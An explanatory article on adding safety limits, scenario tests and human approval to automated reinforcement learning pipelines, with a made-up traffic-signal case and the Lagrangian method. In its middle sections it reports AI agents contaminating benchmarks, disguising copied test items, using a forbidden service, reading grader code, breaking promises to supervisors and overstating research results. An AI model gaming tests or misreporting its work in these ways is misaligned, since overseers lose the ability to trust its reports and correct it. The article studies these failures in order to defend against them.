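# Safeguards for automated reinforcement learning: safety constraints, scenario testing, fairness checks and human approval

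## What an automated pipeline does and which human checks it removes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Engineers use it to train controllers for robots, vehicles and traffic signals, and AI companies use it to train language models that carry out tasks on a computer. Experts have usually had to decide what the program observes, what earns it points and which learning algorithm to run, and to revisit those decisions when training failed. Automated reinforcement learning uses software to make those decisions. The software takes a task description and returns a trained program, in some systems with no human work in between.

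An expert who builds a reinforcement learning system by hand also notices warning signs, such as a robot that moves oddly or a score that climbs too fast. Automating the work removes this informal check. Safety limits, tests across many situations, fairness assessments and required human approval are deliberate ways to restore it. Which of these a project needs depends on what the automated process does at each step.

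### The learning loop

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is what it acts on, which may be a simulator, a software sandbox or a real machine. At each step the agent observes the environment's state and takes an action; the environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number. An episode is one run of this loop from a starting state to an end. The policy is the trained rule that maps the agent's observations to actions, and the reward function is the code or model that computes the reward. Training adjusts the policy, often over millions of steps, to increase the total reward per episode.

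A standard test task is Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that has to move forward. *FARL* (Jin, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the agent receives 27 numbers about the robot's position and motion and returns eight motor commands. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or fewer if the robot fails the simulator's posture check. The task's default reward function rewards forward speed and penalizes effort.

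Textbooks write such a problem as a Markov decision process, (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. R is the reward function. The discount factor γ, a number no greater than 1, makes later rewards count for less: at γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. The aim is a policy π with the highest expected return,

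J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where E averages over the chance in both the environment and the policy. Nothing in this expression stands for what the designers wanted. If they left something out of R, the best policy by this measure has no reason to respect it.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *HARBOR* that this compact notation leaves out a lot of engineering. The states have to match the simulator's output, the actions have to match what the robot's controls accept, and somebody has to set the control frequency, logging and evaluation. They write that practitioners often spend days to weeks on a single new set-up.

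The same loop trains language-model agents. *Singularity-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can build other agents, includes a typical case. The policy is a language model, and an action is a command in a computer terminal. A sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer system, runs the command and returns the output to the model as its next observation. A program called a verifier then checks whether the model has done the task, and the result is the reward. A verifier, or a second model that does the same job, is called a grader and serves as the reward function. The training set has 655 terminal tasks, each with its own fixed verifier. The agent under test has to build the training system around these tasks from a minimal starting framework.

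### From tuned settings to whole tasks

Researchers first automated the choice of settings. *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)* (Parker-Holder, Rajan and colleagues, 2022) cites effective methods from as early as the 1980s. The developers of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, later improved it significantly with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to pick the next settings to try. Researchers put effort into automating this choice because small changes in settings can determine whether a reinforcement learning policy learns at all.

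Their survey writes the expected return as J(θ; ζ), where θ is the numbers inside the policy's neural network and ζ is everything about the training process that somebody still has to specify. Ordinary training searches over θ, and automated reinforcement learning adds an outer search over ζ, which may be one setting or an entire algorithm.

Afshar and colleagues published another overview in the same year. Both surveys covered the stages of the work one at a time, while Mussi, Lombarda and colleagues (2022) set out in *ARLO* to define the whole pipeline as a sequence of stages with stated inputs and outputs. When the agent can interact with an environment, there are three stages: feature engineering (choosing what the agent observes and reshaping the reward), policy generation and policy evaluation. When it must learn from recorded data, two earlier stages collect the data and clean it.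 In every stage except evaluation, the user can fix both the algorithm and its settings, choose an algorithm and let software search for the settings, or leave both to the software. The searches keep whatever scores highest on a performance index. In evaluation, the user must fix both, so a person still chooses how performance is measured.

In one test, Mussi and colleagues used a model of an alpine reservoir whose operator must avoid floods while meeting downstream demand for water. Automatically selecting which past inflows to observe raised the discounted reward from about −1,650 to −1,225. Writing before language models took over the design work, they also warned that automation makes learning less transparent and the resulting model harder to trace, and could lead non-experts to "results not in line with expectations".

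Automation began with reward code. Eureka, a 2023 system, has a language model write a reward function, trains a policy on it and uses the training statistics to revise the code. People still supply the observations and the rest of the set-up.

### Agent², step by step

Wei, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Agent²*, gave a language model nearly the whole job. The user supplies a description of the task, the environment's code and any further context. A "Generator Agent", in their experiments the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with a set of prompts around it, designs the training set-up. The "Target Agent" is the policy that comes out. The work runs in this order:

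1. The model analyses the problem. It writes a structured summary of the objectives, the constraints (including safety or operating limits it can infer), the character of the environment and two or three main difficulties.
2. It writes three pieces of code. One turns the raw state into what the policy observes, one turns the policy's output into commands the environment accepts, and one computes the reward. They wrap around the existing environment, whose dynamics stay as they were.
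3. A verification loop plugs the code in. If it fails, the error message goes back to the model, which writes a new version. If it runs, the pipeline trains a policy, records its score and sends a summary of the training curves to the model as material for the next revision.
4. The model picks a learning algorithm from a list and designs the neural network from a menu of layer types. It then adjusts the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. The prompt allows at most five changes at a time, and asks for changes under 30% unless training is unstable.
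5. A further loop trains a policy with this configuration, scores it and revises the choices made in step 4.

Steps 1 to 3 make up the task stage, and steps 4 and 5 the algorithm stage. Both loops select candidates in the same way. A candidate is a trained policy together with the reward and settings used to produce it. The pipeline stores the best-scoring candidate so far and replaces it if a new one scores higher. Otherwise it keeps the stored candidate and the model tries again, until progress stops or the rounds run out. Most experiments allowed five rounds per stage.

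The headline result is on Ant with TD3, a common learning algorithm, where the score rose 55%, from 3853.8 to 5981.4. All of that gain came from the task stage rather than the algorithm stage. Wei and colleagues tested 19 pairs of task and algorithm and excluded one because its baseline had failed badly. They report that 83% of the other 18 improved after the task stage and 67% improved further after the algorithm stage, though their detailed results show 16 of the 18, or 89%, improving after the task stage. Scores also rose in simulated driving. In small StarCraft battles, the win rate rose from 0.77 to 0.94 on one map and from 0.17 to 0.23 on a harder one.

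The "manual" baseline in these results is the original environment with a software library's default settings, not a setup that an expert spent days tuning to beat the pipeline. The library's published score for Ant with TD3 is 4822.9, higher than the 3853.8 that Wei and colleagues obtained, and the pipeline's gain over the published score is 24%. A stage that keeps the old candidate whenever the new one scores lower cannot record a loss, so the 67% means that in a third of cases five rounds of revision (three on the StarCraft maps) produced nothing better. Some gains are also tiny, such as the rise from 3304 to 3315 for Hopper, a one-legged robot, with one algorithm after the task stage, which may well be luck.

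The pipeline turns a description into a policy that usually scores higher than the defaults, and a user with no training in reinforcement learning could run it.

The pipeline checks only whether the code runs and whether the score rises. Later prompts include the constraints from step 1 as text, but no step measures whether the trained policy follows them. They are therefore not safety constraints in the sense of limits that a policy must respect whatever its reward. The reward prompt includes an instruction to avoid reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, but no step tests for it. The pipeline also does not test how the policy behaves in conditions that the training environment lacks.

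Code that runs is weak evidence even that training will produce a working policy. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how often automated systems produced a sound formulation, code that ran and a successful policy. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, wrote environments that ran in nine of ten trials on each of three robot tasks: a walking humanoid, an arm that lifts an object, and Ant. None of those 27 environments produced a successful policy. Common faults were rewards that did not fit the rules for ending an episode, and secondary reward terms so large that they outweighed the main task reward. The paper's own system, which checks each part of the formulation before writing the next, succeeded in nine of ten trials on Ant and four of ten on each of the other two tasks. A robot that cannot walk is easy to spot, but a candidate that scores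 well for the wrong reason passes both of Agent²'s tests.

### What an engineer notices along the way

Je-Gal and colleagues describe how experts build these systems by hand, going back and forth between the formulation and the simulator and adjusting one after seeing what the other does. Much of the checking happens during these adjustments, and little of it appears in any written procedure, so it is easy to lose the checks when automating the work. The table lists some ordinary habits and the step that replaces them in a pipeline like Agent².

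| What an engineer does by hand | Automated step that takes over | What that step checks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the client what the brief leaves out | Problem analysis | Nothing; the model fills the gaps by inference |
| Decides on each reward term and can say why it is there | Reward generation | The code runs |
| Watches episodes | Training and scoring | The score |
| Doubts a score that looks too good | Choice between candidates | Whether the new score beats the old one |
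| Sees which settings make training fragile | Hyperparameter search | The score under the settings tried |
| Gives up on an approach, or on the project | Repeated revision | Whether progress has stopped or the rounds have run out |

Watching episodes may be the most valuable of these checks. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, gave a simulated humanoid the task of walking to a package, standing behind it and pushing it gently to a target. Eureka, which revises its rewards from numbers alone, produced a policy that throws the package. The benchmark counts this as a success because the package reaches the target, and the statistics don't distinguish the throw from a push, but anyone watching a recording would see the difference at once. In their own system, a vision-language model, which takes in video as well as text, scores each part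 of the task from recordings and explains what went wrong. The pipeline then picks its candidates by those scores. The resulting policies followed the instructions more closely, although the ratings behind that finding come from another AI model, not from people. Building rewards by hand doesn't guarantee good behavior either, since the reward functions that came with the benchmark largely failed on these humanoid tasks.

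A sceptical engineer also checks how a score came about. Jin and colleagues trained several candidates on a small navigation task in which the agent must fetch a key, open a door and leave. One candidate succeeded in 79.9% of episodes after 75,000 training steps but in only 5.2% after 300,000. Another began at 8% and reached 99.5% by halfway through training. A pipeline that stopped early and kept the higher-scoring candidate would have chosen the wrong one. Their pipeline, FARL, searches over observations, rewards, algorithms and settings together. It restores part of this scrutiny by using a language model to examine whether higher reward goes with better performance on the task, and whether individual episodes contradict an apparent improvement. The model must then predict the effect of a proposed change before the pipeline tests it.

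Some pipelines restore routine checks as gates, automatic tests that a stage must pass before the next one starts. In HARBOR, a system that Li and colleagues built, one gate sends random commands to a robot arm and confirms that the arm goes where the commands point. If a stage keeps failing, the system refers it to the user. Li and colleagues ran a five-stage pipeline on a cube-pushing task ten times with gates and ten times without. With gates, 48 of the 50 stage runs succeeded, compared with 41 without them. In the runs without gates, one stage reported success all ten times but hid a defect in the code that renders the robot on screen, which people would need to watch an episode. The experiment is small and covers one easy task. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that passing every gate does not guarantee that the final policy is what the user meant.

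Automation can also remove a person's check on the evaluation itself. An engineer who writes both the test and the training code knows when one has leaked into the other. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) explains that when a coding agent may edit everything, a revision to the reward, the data or the evaluation script can change the measurement meant to judge that revision. FARL avoids this by using an evaluator that a person supplies and the pipeline cannot alter. It also needs a separate evaluator because totals from two different reward functions are not comparable. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) likewise let a language model design observations and rewards but require an outside measure of success, and they expect the search to become much harder where no reliable measure exists. In *ENPIRE* (2026),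 which automates reward design for real robots, people only have to record a few minutes of successes and failures and state how accurate and how fast the reward must be. In its example, the agent may study its errors on the recordings set aside for testing, but it may not train on them or change how the pipeline computes the metric.

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) presents a system that derives its own performance metrics from the task description, with no human-defined measure. Its average candidate fails, so it relies on running many times and picking the best result, as judged by the metrics it generated. If the task description omits something, the reward and the metrics will probably omit it too, in which case comparing candidates won't reveal the omission.

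Pipelines for language models show the same drift. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), AI agents are given a base model and a target test, then choose the data and method and do the rest of the training themselves. *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026) describes a loop in which the model being trained uses summaries of its failures to redesign its training environment between rounds. These systems also seem poor at the last habit in the table. *RSI-Prime* (2026) reports a finding by Lim and colleagues that the agents they studied could repeatedly repair code and rerun training but rarely revised their initial strategy in response to the results.

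### An invented example: a city's traffic signals

The following case is invented. A city has 40 junctions with traffic lights, all on fixed timetables that its engineers last revised years ago. The transport department acquires an automated pipeline of the Agent² type and gives it a one-sentence instruction to reduce average vehicle delay at the city's junctions. The department also supplies a simulator of the road network that it has calibrated with a year of vehicle counts.

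Here, the state is the queue on each approach, which lights are green and for how long, and which pedestrians have pressed a button. Every five seconds, the policy decides whether to keep the current green light at each junction or switch to another. The simulator supplies P, the way traffic responds. An episode is one simulated day. The pipeline writes the reward function itself and compares candidates by mean delay per vehicle over a set of ordinary weekdays.

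Over a weekend the pipeline trains 200 candidates, and on Monday it delivers the one with the lowest delay, 31 seconds per vehicle compared with 44 under the old timetables. The code ran and the score improved, but no one has watched any of the simulated junctions. An engineer who had tuned the lights by hand would probably have asked where the 13 seconds came from. Some of the answer is in the simulator's logs, which record how long pedestrians wait at each crossing, which vehicles are buses or ambulances, and in which district each trip begins. None of this was in the department's sentence or is counted in the score.

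## How an automated pipeline produces a bad policy

A pipeline that keeps whichever candidate scores highest can produce a bad policy for five main reasons. The reward may omit something people care about, or the policy may find a way to score well without doing the task. The environment or the grader may be faulty. Training may cover a narrower range of conditions than the policy will meet in use. An AI agent that runs the pipeline may report a better result than it achieved. Several of these problems can occur in the same run, and the score alone is rarely enough to distinguish them.

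### Rewards that leave something out

In the traffic example, the department asked only for lower average vehicle delay. Suppose the pipeline writes the obvious reward, which subtracts five points every five seconds for each queued vehicle. The points lost over a simulated day equal the total waiting time in seconds, so the reward matches the instruction exactly.

At one junction, 1,900 vehicles an hour arrive on the main road and 100 on the side street. The winning candidate keeps the main road's light green for much longer than the old timetable did, with these results:

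| Average wait | Old timetable | Winning candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Main-road vehicles | 43 s | 23 s |
| Side-street vehicles | 63 s | 183 s |
| All vehicles | 44 s | 31 s |
| Pedestrians crossing the main road | 50 s | 240 s |

The new average for all vehicles is 0.95 × 23 + 0.05 × 183 = 31 seconds. For each side-street driver who waits two minutes longer, 19 main-road drivers save 20 seconds each, so the policy gains 380 points and loses 120. The sum excludes pedestrians. Stopping traffic for them loses points and earns none, so the highest-scoring policy would never do it.

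Longer training or a better algorithm makes this worse, because the policy gets better at exactly what the reward measures. A pipeline like Agent², which checks that the code runs and the score rises, would not detect the problem. Measurements outside the score, such as the longest wait on any approach, show what the reward omits, but someone has to decide to look at them.

Language-model agents have the same problem when the grader checks only the final outcome. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a training environment that Uber built for customer-support agents. Its outcome reward compares the final state of the simulated records with a correct answer, but doesn't check what the agent tells the customer. With this reward alone, agents misrepresented constraints in about 40% of the episodes that earned a reward, and fabricated information in about 3.8%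 of episodes. The paper doesn't explain how the team counted these cases, so the rates are a rough guide at best. In response, the team added a check that compares the agent's factual claims with the data its tools returned, and another that counts records before and after the episode to catch any that the agent created needlessly.

### Why success is not enough

Many pipelines judge candidates by a separate measure of success that a person wrote, which gives them a second chance to catch a bad reward. The best-known early example is the system that Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built for simulated robots. It worked in rounds:

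1. A language model, GPT-4, received the task description and the environment's source code and wrote 16 reward functions.
2. Eureka trained a policy on each one and scored it with F, a measure of task performance that came with the benchmark.
3. It took the reward whose policy scored highest and summarized how F and each term of that reward had changed during training.
4. GPT-4 used the summary to write 16 modified versions, and the next round began.

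Five runs of five rounds each covered up to 400 reward functions per task. The search looks for the reward R that maximizes F(A(R)), where A is the learning algorithm that turns a reward into a policy. The language model can change R freely, but F stays fixed, so if F leaves something out, searching over more rewards won't add it.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot. They report that its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, since the detailed results describe Eureka as matching or beating the human rewards on all nine tasks of one benchmark and 15 of 20 on the other, or 24 of 29 in total. The comparison was otherwise demanding, because the researchers who designed the tasks had written the human rewards, and Eureka used training settings that suited those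 rewards. By 2023, a language model could write rewards about as well as experts, as measured by F.

Lee and colleagues' Reward Design Agent keeps Eureka's search but picks the winner by averaging its vision-language model's scores for the recordings across the subtasks. In one run of the package-pushing task, the humanoid robot at first moved the package by leaning its torso against it. The analysis recorded weak hand contact. The next version of the reward multiplied the points for moving the package by a measure of contact with both hands, so pushing without hands earned almost no points.

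The same run shows why selecting on success alone is a problem. The success rate reached 100% within the first two rounds, while the policy's alignment score was only 0.30. This score is a different AI model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how closely the behavior follows the instruction. Alignment rose to about 0.68 over the following rounds. Selecting on success would not have favored the later candidates over the early one, because all of them had a 100% success rate.

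Lee and colleagues compared the two systems on 12 tabletop manipulation tasks and four humanoid tasks, with the same language model and computing budget for both:

| Tasks | Measure | Reward Design Agent | Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 manipulation | Alignment | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 12 manipulation | Success | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 4 humanoid | Alignment | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| 4 humanoid | Success | 0.42 | 0.52 |

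Both systems succeeded every time at lifting a peg upright, but the alignment score was 0.46 for Eureka and 1.00 for the newer Reward Design Agent. The Reward Design Agent had a lower success rate than Eureka on five of the 16 tasks. Some of those differences may be due to chance, since each task had only three training runs and one failed run can lower the success rate by a third.

The judge that scores alignment can be wrong, like any other grader. It gave a perfect score to the Reward Design Agent's policy on a basketball task, even though the policy never succeeded and the judge's instructions reserve full marks for behavior that achieves every goal. That task accounts for more than half of the system's lead in alignment on the humanoid tasks. A pipeline should require both success and alignment, and people should check some of the judge's ratings against the recordings.

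### Reward hacking

Average vehicle delay really did fall in the side-street example, so starving the side street is not reward hacking. It would be reward hacking if the simulator counted delay only for vehicles inside the road network and a candidate policy exploited this by letting queues grow back to the edge of the map. New vehicles could not enter, and their waiting would not count, so the score would improve while drivers waited longer.

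Automation makes this more likely because the pipeline searches over many rewards and candidates. Each attempt could exploit a gap between the score and the task, and selection favors the candidates that do. If one candidate in a hundred exploits such a gap, a batch of 200 independent candidates has about an 87% chance of including at least one, and the pipeline may well select it.

AI agents that run the training themselves can also cheat on the final test. In *PostTrainBench*, each agent has ten hours on one high-end processor to train one of four small language models to score higher on one of seven tests. The agent may not train on the test questions, alter the evaluation code or submit a different model. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent when the paper appeared in March 2026, reached a weighted average of 23.2%. The untrained models scored 7.5%, and the official versions, which their developers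 had tuned for general use, scored 51.1%. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several later systems that raised scores by giving the agent a more structured workflow.

An AI judge that audited the agents' code and data raised 23 flags for contamination across five agents. Some agents loaded the test questions as training data. Others copied questions into examples they labeled "synthetic", and in one case Opus 4.6 renamed the functions in copied problems, which disguised their source. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it was not allowed to generate training data through OpenAI's paid service. Hours later, after repeated failures, it did so. By then, the restriction had probably dropped out of its context window.

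Opus 4.6 accounts for 12 of the 23 flags, in 84 runs, and the paper infers that more capable agents are better at finding exploits. That may be true, but the evidence is weak because Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second and had no flags.

Reward hacking can be so common that evaluators cannot reliably measure a system's ability. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider either figure robust.

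Training against a grader can also change what a model does in other situations. The model may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, even when its users or developers want something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It differs from reward hacking because a reward-seeking model may behave well as long as the grader rewards good behavior. This makes reward-seeking hard to detect, since the model will usually act like one that does what its developers want.

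To tell them apart, the team, from the safety organization Apollo Research and OpenAI, gave models false beliefs about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards some behavior f, while another authority, such as the company's leadership, prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies do f:

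grader gap = rate of f (grader prefers f) − rate of f (grader prefers the opposite).

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader over the other authority. Højmark and colleagues measured this gap in saved models from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then cannot complete its task without it. A model from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Its gap was 78 percentage points, compared with 16 (40% against 24%) for an earlier model from the run. In a separate test on coding style, training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to hack rewards raised its average gap from 33 points to 86.

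These results cover only certain coding and honesty tests, the trend in o3 varied across tests, and released models do get safety training. Still, the results suggest that a model's good behavior in a test can depend on its believing that somebody is grading for it. Højmark and colleagues also cite studies, including one by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), that found that training on open reward hacking increases misaligned behavior on prompts unlike those in training. Inoculation prompting, which reduces the mismatch between what developers intend and what training rewards, only partly prevents this.

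Reward hacking often shows up as a sudden jump in the score, or as a score that rises while other measures of the same task stay flat. With language models, it may also be visible in the transcripts. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, some saved versions of o3 searched for the grader's code and read it in up to a third of samples.

### Faulty environments and graders

A flaw in the environment or the grader can lead an agent to cheat, possibly without knowing it. One of the tests in *PostTrainBench*, BFCL, measures how well a model calls software functions. A public website hosts the BFCL data with the test questions in a section labeled "train". In its ten-hour runs, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four base models on these questions. The paper describes this as a failure to recognize what the data was, and the same agent had stated elsewhere that it should avoid contamination.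 Whether or not the agent understood what it was doing, the resulting scores are not a valid measure of how well the models call functions.

When many environments share code, one fault can affect nearly all of them. In its work on monitoring models' reasoning, OpenAI described a coding agent that, during training, discovered two reward hacks affecting nearly all of its environments. Hiding the tests does not fully prevent reward hacking, because a grader that returns feedback to the agent can leak information about them. Højmark and colleagues mention METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about a hidden set of tests.

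Sometimes the grader receives information that it should not have, such as the model's reasoning. Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and developers read it for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI's monitor, which had access to the coding agent's reasoning and actions, was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert tests. But if the reward depends on the reasoning, training may teach the model to write reasoning that looks good while it continues to misbehave. Developers therefore try to keep the reasoning out of the reward function.

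At Anthropic this separation failed more than once, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research. Anthropic disclosed in a risk report on its Claude Mythos model that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate, earlier error had exposed far fewer episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after finding that one. Such a fault may not produce odd scores, so the reliable way to find it is to inspect exactly what the grader receives.

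Other faults are easier to catch. The grader is broken if it rewards an agent that does nothing, or gives no reward to a solution known to be correct. An engineer can check for both in minutes, before training starts.

### Training conditions narrower than use

Even with a sound reward and a sound environment, an agent can learn the wrong behaviour if training conditions never vary in the ways that matter. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a well-known video game example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same study. The agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin. Both rules earn the same reward in training, so more training of the same kind can't separate them, but moving the coin does.

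The traffic policy was trained on a year of vehicle counts, and the pipeline compared candidates on ordinary weekdays. The policy may have learned that the main road is always busier than the side street. If a burst water pipe closes the main road and diverts its traffic down the side street, the policy could keep giving the empty main road a green light. The typical sign of this problem is a sharp drop in performance after a change that a competent engineer would consider minor.

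Training a language model for a single test narrows it in a different way. In *PostTrainBench*, GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought the base model Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, while Google's general-purpose version scored 67%. This is the same agent that kept training on BFCL's test questions. Flagged runs get the untrained model's score, so the 89% is valid only if the judge missed nothing. The paper notes that ten hours of training for one test produces a more specialized model. A company that replaced Google's version because of that score might get a model that was worse at everything else.

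### Reports that overstate the result

In many pipelines, the agent that does the work also writes the account of it, and the person who approves the policy may read little else. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined such accounts in October 2026. It gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a new training technique (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The benchmark was a technique that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

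Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to matching the human method. By a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. At equal training time, and without the gains that Epoch AI ruled out of scope, it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models nevertheless reported improvements. They had repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a higher score, and their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the new methods at length without making clear that they were unhelpful, already known, or both. Owen and Bye don't claim to know whether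 this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. In a later test, GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of the human method, which it had probably seen in its training data, and did not mention where the idea came from.

This evidence covers only one task and a handful of models, but Buntz reports that OpenAI, in its own documentation for GPT-5.6, also acknowledges cases of the model "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". Owen and Bye conclude that a person has to check all of the agent's research, which removes part of the benefit of automating it. A reviewer can start by comparing the number of runs in the logs with the number in the report, and by repeating the winning run from scratch. If the gain was luck, it will probably shrink or disappear when the run is repeated.

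### Which safeguard addresses which hazard

The table uses three terms for safeguards. A shield is a component outside the policy that checks each proposed action and replaces unsafe ones. Sealed scenarios are tests whose contents and results are hidden from the pipeline while it designs and selects candidates. A human checkpoint stops the pipeline until a named person approves, rejects or asks for changes.

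| Hazard | How it might show in the traffic project | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The reward omits something | Average delay falls while pedestrians and side streets wait longer | Safety constraints on the longest wait, with a shield to enforce them; fairness checks by district; a human checkpoint on the reward before training |
| Reward hacking | Measured delay falls, but fewer vehicles finish their trips | An evaluator that the pipeline cannot edit; sealed scenarios; people watching episodes |
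| Faulty environment or grader | Simulated queues do not match those on the street | Tests of the simulator and grader before training; a human checkpoint for any change to them |
| Training narrower than use | Delay soars when a road closes or a detector fails | Tests across many scenarios; a shield that stays active in use |
| Overstated report | A fresh run does not reproduce the 31 seconds | A separate team running the sealed scenarios; complete logs at the human checkpoint before release |

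## Setting safety limits and enforcing them

Engineers who know about a harm in advance can penalize it in the reward function, add a limit on it to the training problem, or block harmful actions with a check between the policy and the environment.

| Method | What people choose | What they can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | Points lost per violation | Nothing definite about how often violations happen |
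| Limit in the training objective | The average amount of harm they will accept | Average harm near or below the limit in the training environment, if training goes well |
| Block on actions | A rule that every action must pass | No rule-breaking action takes effect, as long as the check is running and its model of the environment is right |

Adding a penalty for unsafe behavior is easy, but choosing its size is hard. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay enough, the highest-scoring policy is to drive recklessly and pay the fines. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the accompanying paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, points out that designers cannot check before training which penalty will produce the safety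 level they want. With a limit, engineers instead choose an acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

In the traffic project, a penalty could produce odd results that the department never chose. Suppose the reward subtracts 50 points for each pedestrian who waits more than 90 seconds. Holding the main road on red for 20 seconds delays about 11 vehicles by an average of 10 seconds each, which subtracts just over 100 points. The system therefore keeps a lone pedestrian waiting but lets three people cross together. Late at night, when few vehicles arrive, the same penalty is enough to let a lone pedestrian cross too.

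### Writing a limit into the training problem

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function C, which measures the harm at each step, and a limit d. The expected total cost has the same form as the expected reward, written J_R from here on:

J_C(π) = E[ C(s₀, a₀) + γ C(s₁, a₁) + γ² C(s₂, a₂) + … ].

The training problem becomes

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

If there are several harms, each has its own cost function and limit. In the traffic project, the department chooses the share of pedestrians who wait more than 90 seconds as the cost. The simulator calculates this share at the end of each simulated day and records it as a single undiscounted cost, so J_C is the expected daily share. The department sets the limit at d = 0.05.

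Ray and colleagues argue that limits suit safety requirements because, past some point, reducing a harm further usually doesn't make anyone meaningfully safer. They also expect cost functions to carry over between tasks, since a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building. Critics object that a designer can get a cost function wrong as easily as a reward, so constraints only move the problem from one to the other. Ray and colleagues reply that engineers can learn cost functions from human data, just as they learn rewards. The objection is stronger for an automated pipeline, because a language model that left pedestrians out of the reward would probably leave them out of the cost function too. People should therefore write the costs and limits, even if the pipeline writes everything else.

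### The Lagrangian method

Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms maximize a single number, and the Lagrangian method gives them one. It combines the reward and the limit by means of a multiplier λ, which is never negative:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d).

Training adjusts the policy to maximize L and adjusts λ to minimize it. If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, so raising λ lowers L without bound. If the policy is within the limit, L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals J_R. The policy with the highest worst-case L is therefore the one with the highest reward among those that respect the limit.

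The rule for updating λ follows from the slope of L. Its derivative with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), so a downhill step of size η changes λ to λ + η(J_C − d). A negative λ would pay the policy for causing harm, so the rule stops at zero:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).

Between updates, the learning algorithm trains the policy on reward minus λ times cost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned price of violation. With d = 0.05, η = 10 and a starting price of λ = 1, three rounds might go like this:

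| Round | Measured cost J_C | J_C − d | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | +0.07 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.08 | +0.03 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 1.9 |

In round 2 the policy is already improving, but λ keeps rising because the cost is still above the limit. In round 3 the policy is within the limit, and λ barely falls. According to *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), this lag makes the policy behave unsafely while λ is small and too cautiously once λ has grown, and training can swing between the two.

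Several remedies make the price respond faster. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed one in 2020 that borrows the PID controller from engineering. It sets λ using the current excess, the accumulated excess and the rate at which the cost is changing. Belouadah and colleagues instead add a temporary surcharge, so that the price in force is

λ + α w max(0, J_C − d).

α sets how much of the excess each update is meant to remove, and w is larger where the cost responds weakly to changes in the policy. The extra penalty is zero once the policy is within the limit, so the solutions of the original problem don't change. They report that policies return to safety faster on navigation and walking tasks. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) also changes how λ responds, and its method met its average-cost budget in all six settings tested.

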